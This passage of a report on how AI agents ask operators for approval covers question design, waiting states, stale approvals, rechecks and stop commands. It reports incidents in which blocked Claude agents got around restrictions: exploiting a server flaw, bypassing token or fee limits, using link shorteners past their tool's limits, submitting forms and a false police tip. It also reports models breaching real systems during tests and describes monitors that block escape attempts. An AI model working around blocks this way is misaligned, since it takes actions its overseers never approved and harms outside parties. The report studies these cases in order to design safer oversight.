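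When an agent asks a question, it should also say what it has not checked. Reviewers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies needed to know what the agent had looked for but not found, and which sources it had not examined. An ordinary record of the agent's actions doesn't make this clear.

The case for an "I cannot tell" button rests on accidents and arithmetic rather than a direct test. The Austin assistant had to give one answer to a question that combined two facts. Suppose an operator answers 100 questions, is sure about 90 and gets two of those wrong, then guesses the other ten and gets five wrong, so *h* is 7%. With the button, the ten guesses become safe stops, and only two wrong answers remain. In the running example, asking is then worthwhile as long as each stop costs less than 400. This assumes that operators use the button when they are unsure, which they might not do if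 they are in a hurry or their employer measures their speed.

The case for explaining what happens after each answer is also partly an inference. Hossain and colleagues tested a statement of what approval would do, but not of what refusal would do. The rest comes from accidents such as the 2015 Watchkeeper crash, in which the crew overrode an unexplained warning.

### Should the agent give its own opinion?

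Seeing the agent's estimate can help an operator, but it can also pull their answer towards the agent's mistake, an effect called anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment and then saw an AI's suggestion. On average, they moved about halfway towards it, whether this made their answer better or worse. The effect was stronger under time pressure.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 35,613 judgements by 416 people. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. That may be acceptable if the aim is a higher average score, but an agent escalates so that the operator can catch its errors.

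An operator may treat an agent's agreement as independent confirmation even when both relied on the same data. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect and shows that it makes people count the shared evidence twice.

Tone may matter less. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) varied the tone of AI-written explanations and found no significant overall effect on decisions, although it did not test approval requests.

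A sensible compromise is to have the operator answer from the evidence first, then show them the agent's estimate and let them revise their answer. The operator's first answer is then more independent, and a disagreement is a sign to both that something needs checking. This process takes longer, so it suits rare and serious decisions better than routine ones.

### An old database table

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer database to a new server. It has copied the data and wants to delete a table called `customers_old`. Company privacy rules don't allow leftover customer data to stay on the old server for more than 30 days. A poor question would be:

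> The move is almost complete. Delete the unused table `customers_old`? Yes / No

The word "unused" assumes the very thing the user needs to decide. A user who has no other information can only accept the agent's judgement, so *h* is about the same as *p* and the question achieves almost nothing. A better version would be:

> May I permanently delete the table `customers_old` from the old server? You told me to "Keep anything billing still uses." At 14:05 today, the table had 48,210 rows, of which 47,998 match the new database and 212 do not. A program called `month_end` last read the table nine days ago, and I could not search the finance team's own scripts. If you choose "Delete", we lose the 212 unmatched rows for good, and `month_end` may stop working. If you choose "Keep for now", nothing changes on the old server and I continue with the rest of the move, but we must decide within 30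 days. If you choose "I cannot tell", I keep the table and ask the finance team. I will show you my own estimate after you choose, and you can then change your answer.

If the agent estimates a 15% chance that someone still needs the table, and losing it would cost $20,000, deleting it without asking has an expected loss of $3,000. If the better question cuts the user's chance of answering wrongly to 2%, the expected loss falls to $400 plus about a minute of the user's time. The agent could improve the question further by first finding out what `month_end` does, which might also show that it doesn't need to ask.

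## Designs since 2023: waiting, checking the answer and resuming

An agent that has asked whether it may delete `customers_old` might get an answer in a minute or in a week. Until then it needs a fallback state. Designers have four main choices:

| While waiting | Works well when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold | Nobody needs the system to move or finish | The stop blocks other people, or something expires |
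| Continue with other work | The other work doesn't depend on the answer | The work changes the thing the operator is deciding about |
| Undo the last step | Nobody else has used the result | Others have built on it, or it can't be recalled |
| Proceed after a timeout | A wrong action does less harm than a delay | The operator is silent because they are busy or away |

Robotaxis usually stop while they wait for help. Tandon and colleagues list cases in which stopping caused harm. In 2025 a food-delivery robot blocked a fire engine, and in 2023 San Francisco's transport agency complained that robotaxis repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and held up buses and trams. A stopped software agent rarely blocks anyone, but what it is working on may expire. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomicity for Agents* that a one-time login code can run out before an agent submits it, and that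 an agent that keeps retrying may get locked out. It is safer to get the user's approval before requesting the code.

An agent can save time by continuing with other work while it waits, if it can tell which steps depend on the answer. The database agent can keep moving other tables, but it must not edit `month_end`, because the user's decision depends partly on what that program does. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that sits between an agent and the databases or services it changes. When test workflows failed partway through, EffectMatch kept the completed steps and held back only the failed step and those that depended on it.

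Undoing a step is easy if the change is still a draft. EffectMatch keeps an agent's changes to some databases as drafts until it has inspected them, but it can't do this with a remote service that has already applied the change. The hardest case is a payment request whose reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether there is a payment to undo, and sending the request again could pay the supplier twice.

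An agent that proceeds after a timeout treats silence as approval. In the earlier example with an 8% chance of error, stopping was better than acting alone. That remains true when the operator is silent, because silence isn't evidence about whether the agent's choice is right. Operators are also most likely to be silent when many systems need help at once, so this kind of timeout removes the human check from a whole queue of cases.

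OpenAI and Anthropic both designed alarms that stop their own models by default. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. A model that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in half an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task, and then alerts a person. This design requires a more accurate alarm, because every false one ends a task.

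### When a blocked agent keeps going

All of these designs assume that an agent waits when something blocks it, but some agents look for a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own tool for fetching web pages.

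Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In one case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

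Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact. As examples, they can't show how often a blocked agent does this, and none of them tests an agent waiting for a particular person to reply. But an agent that treats a missing token as an obstacle might treat an unanswered question the same way. If the database agent can't delete the table, it might empty the table instead, or run a clean-up script that deletes it.

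Anthropic is changing its training to make this behaviour less likely. A designer can also enforce the wait through permissions instead of relying on the agent to cooperate. If the agent's account can't delete or empty tables until a separate program receives an approval and grants permission, the agent has far fewer ways to go ahead without approval.

### Approving one state and acting on another

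Programmers have long called the problem of out-of-date answers a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe to open, an attacker swaps the file, and the program opens the wrong one. When a person approves an agent's action, the check happens when the system captures what the person sees, and the use happens when the agent acts.

Researchers have only recently begun to study these errors in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, lists just two papers on them.

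*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, an error was possible because the agent had to read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it had not changed. Rewriting the users' requests to discourage such plans only reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53. Merging two steps into one tool worked much better, cutting the average gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. All the remedies together lowered the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks.

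Jiang and colleagues counted the mistakes ten web agents made on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites that changed after the agent had looked at them. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was choosing its next action. Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three chose buttons by their identity in the page's code instead of their position on the screen, so a pop-up that covered a button didn't mislead them. They still failed whenever a price changed or a code expired.

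Neither study put a person between the check and the use. The gaps they measured lasted about two seconds between tool calls and about ten seconds for a web agent's planning, while a user may take hours to approve something. If a record changes at random, once a day on average, the chance that it changes is about 0.01% within ten seconds, 0.35% within five minutes and 28% within eight hours. Human approval catches some errors, but the delay makes the agent much more likely to act on outdated information unless it checks again before acting.

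### Tying an approval to what the person saw

A designer can reduce stale approvals by limiting each approval to one exact action in one state, letting it expire, and rechecking the state just before the agent acts.

EffectMatch waits for an answer, checks it and then resumes. Suppose a user approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and the company then blocks the supplier. The old approval no longer matches the current state, so EffectMatch rejects the change. It also marks each approval as used before the action starts, so if the system crashes midway, it can't use the same approval to pay again.

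Zhang and colleagues switched off individual checks to see what each one prevented:

| Check | Faulty cases | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval works only once | Agent presents it again | 20 rejected | 20 duplicate actions |
| Approval belongs to this task and state | It belongs to another run of the task | 45 rejected | 45 accepted |
| Result matches the approval | Agent produces a wrong result | 144 rejected | 144 saved |
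| System records any mismatch | A later step depends on the faulty one | 20 blocked | 20 went ahead |

The researchers designed each fault so that the check should catch it, which makes the perfect scores less impressive than they look. The scores show that no other part of the system made these checks redundant, but they don't measure how often such faults happen in ordinary work.

Reviewers can't see some errors before the agent acts. For example, a database may automatically send a notification whenever an invoice changes, even though nobody approved the notification. Zhang and colleagues made 38 pairs of cases that looked identical beforehand, one with a hidden side effect and one without. A reviewer who saw only the request had to approve both cases in a pair or neither. Comparing the result with what was approved distinguished the two cases in all 38 pairs. When a system can hold an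 action as a draft, this comparison should come before the change becomes permanent.

Jiang and colleagues tested the recheck on one web agent that had failed in all 14 cases. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions that pages can change made no measurable difference. They then added a monitor that tracked the page while the agent planned an action, and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. With the monitor, the agent made no mistaken actions in ten runs of each case. The recheck took less than 0.05 seconds and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click.

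But the score counts mistakes avoided, not tasks finished. For example, cancelling a login after the code has expired avoids a mistake but doesn't log the user in. Jiang and colleagues also warn that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can trigger needless pauses. An approval should therefore depend only on the facts that mattered to the decision. For a ticket, these include the price, date and seat, but not a nearby advertisement. A good question already lists those facts, so the system can save them with the answer and later check whether they have changed.

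An expiry time on an approval covers changes that the recheck can't detect. If a relevant fact changes once a day on average and the designer will accept a 1% chance of acting on outdated information, the approval should last about 14 minutes, or about seven hours if the fact changes once a month.

The control layer for agents described in *Faramesh* (2026) also handles cases in which the rules have changed. When a person approves an action, the system records the approval as a new fact and evaluates the action again under all of its current rules, so approval alone doesn't authorise the action. This resembles how robotaxi companies describe remote assistance, except that here the rules determine whether the action goes ahead, rather than the agent's own judgement.

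### Answers that contradict the evidence

Rechecking catches answers that have gone out of date, but not those that were wrong from the start, like the "No" in Austin.

Whether an agent should question a user's answer depends partly on what the answer is about. If the user says nobody uses `customers_old` but the log shows that a program read it an hour ago, the agent has evidence the user may not have seen. If the user says the unmatched rows don't matter, the agent usually has no better information and should accept the answer.

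People can also give an agent false information before it starts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. A response from a real outside system would have been evidence that the testers were wrong. Pausing to ask "Is this still a simulation?" would have caused little trouble compared with breaking into a stranger's computer.

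An agent that accepts every answer repeats its operator's mistakes. Letting the agent reject answers could prevent some of these mistakes, but the operator would no longer have the final say, and agents are often overconfident. In the invented example with 10,000 situations, suppose each question has only two possible answers. The operator then contradicts the system's own choice 94 times and is right in 72 of those cases. If the system followed its own judgement whenever the two disagreed, it would avoid the 22 errors that the operator introduced but make the 72 that the operator had corrected.

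The agent can instead pause and ask again, showing the operator the evidence that conflicts with the answer. If this leads operators to correct half of the 22 wrong answers, it removes 11 errors. But it can also lead them to abandon correct answers, and if they abandon more than 11 of the 72, it does net harm. The agent should therefore show the evidence ("the log has a read at 13:10") without arguing for its own choice. For a serious decision, it can ask a second person who hasn't seen the first answer.

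An agent that pauses to ask again leaves authority with the operator, while one that refuses and proceeds with a different plan takes it away. A middle course is to refuse a dangerous instruction and stay in the fallback state, as German law requires of driverless vehicles. Asking again until the operator gives the expected answer can also weaken the operator's authority, so one repeat is a reasonable limit. If the operator confirms the answer, the agent should carry it out or, if the possible harm is severe, stay stopped and refer the question to someone else.

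An agent should never delay a stop command by questioning it. An unnecessary stop usually wastes some time, but an agent that can question the command may continue the action that alarmed the operator. "Stop" must mean abandoning the task and entering the safest available state, which isn't always off. Cutting the engine at 40 feet destroyed a Watchkeeper drone, so a drone just above the runway may need to climb and circle instead.

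*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, makes a stop final, so if one person stops the agent while it is waiting for another's approval, that approval no longer has any effect. But the agent's code checks for pauses and stops only between actions, so a long command already running might finish first. A team that needs faster stops has to be able to end the running command from outside.

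### Handing the work back

Suppose a user takes over from a shopping agent to correct the delivery address, then hands back control. The new address adds $12 for shipping and moves delivery to the following week, and the user may not notice either change. If the agent relies on what the page showed before the correction, it may pay a total the user never approved for a delivery that arrives too late.

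The agent that reported times from the old starting point made a similar mistake. Jiang and colleagues' tests of web agents show that an agent's information can become misleading within just ten seconds.

Some of the best evidence on resuming comes from crashes rather than human takeovers. Zhang and colleagues interrupted multistep tasks at different points, then started new processes that had to decide from saved records whether to continue. If the first process ended before saving its work, the new ones did not continue. In 90 runs, the first process ended after saving a correct result but before recording that it was correct. The new processes did not continue in any of these runs, even though it would have been safe. Stopping is a sensible default for an agent that can't tell whether a step succeeded, but someone then has to resolve each case.

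In another test, the researchers changed the title of an item on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after the agent's request. EffectMatch read the item again, detected all 40 mismatches and blocked the next step. It couldn't determine who had changed the title or whether the change was deliberate, but a person who hands back control can supply that information.

The agent therefore needs to determine what the person changed, which changes they want to keep, and which completed steps it should redo. It shouldn't rely on the person to remember all this. It can record the relevant files, page fields and settings at takeover, compare them with the current ones at handback, and ask about any difference it can't explain. This serves the same purpose as matching two consoles before a transfer, but a software agent can check its own settings automatically. Approvals from before the takeover should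 lapse if the person changed any fact they depended on.

When control passes from the agent to a person, the person needs to know what the agent has finished, what it has left half done, what it can't undo, what it has assumed and what is still running. For example, a user who takes over a database while the agent's copying job is still running may overwrite new data without either of them noticing.

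### What happened to the old table

The user in the database example answers at 16:30. They have found that the 212 unmatched rows are test accounts and that `month_end` now reads the new database, so they choose "Delete". The agent shows its estimate of a 15% chance that someone still needs the table, and the user keeps their answer. The agent schedules the deletion for 20:00, after the nightly backup.

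At 18:40, a refund service fails to reach the new server and switches to the old table. The approval was correct when the user gave it, but by 20:00 it is out of date.

The system has saved the approval with its conditions. It allows one deletion of `customers_old` before midnight, provided that the table still has 48,210 rows and that no program has used it since the question. The recheck finds 48,214 rows and a read one minute ago. The agent cancels the deletion, keeps the table and sends a new question:

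> I have not deleted `customers_old`. After you approved the deletion at 16:30, a program called `refunds` started using the table and added four rows, which are not in the new database. Deleting it now would lose those rows and could stop refunds. If you choose "Keep for now", I will ask the refunds team why their program switched. If you choose "Delete anyway", I will save the four rows to the new database first. If you do not answer, I will keep the table and ask again tomorrow. We still have to decide within 30 days.

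Another program could still start using the table in the short time between the recheck and the deletion. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, let the agent prevent this by locking, checking and deleting the table as a single operation. The agent also can't keep the table indefinitely while it waits for an answer, because of the 30-day limit. If nobody has answered as the limit approaches, the agent should ask whoever is responsible for the privacy rules rather than treat silence as permission.

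Without the recheck, the deletion would have met both criteria for an interaction error. The agent would have kept the table if the user had never answered, and a competent engineer doing the whole job would probably have checked the table's activity just before deleting it.

### What a team can log

A team that runs its own agents can collect data that accident records lack:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
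|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | Share of wrong answers that the system acted on |
| Right answers rejected | Share of right answers that the system did not act on |
| Late answers | Share of answers for which a relevant fact changed before the system acted or cancelled |
| Age of the picture | Time from capturing what the operator saw to acting on the answer |
| Workarounds while waiting | Attempts to reach the blocked result by another route |
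| Stopping delay | Time from a stop command to the system's last action |
| Errors after handback | Errors per 100 actions soon after a handback, compared with similar work without one |

The first two measures require someone to identify wrong answers. Reviewing only the answers that led to complaints would miss most of them, so the team should review a random sample. The sample has to be fairly large, because if reviewers find five wrong answers in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The team can also plant questions with known answers, provided nobody acts on the replies.

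A team that counts only the late answers the system acted on can't tell whether the recheck is working or the situation seldom changes, so it also needs to count the late answers the recheck caught. It needs to compare errors after handback with errors on equally difficult work, because people tend to take over when a task is already going badly.

Before it sees each answer, the agent should also record what it would have done without it. Reviewers can then compare its choices with the operator's, which gives the team its own figures for *s* and *w* in the break-even rule. If operators improve decisions about deleting data but worsen decisions about file names, for example, the agent should stop asking about file names.
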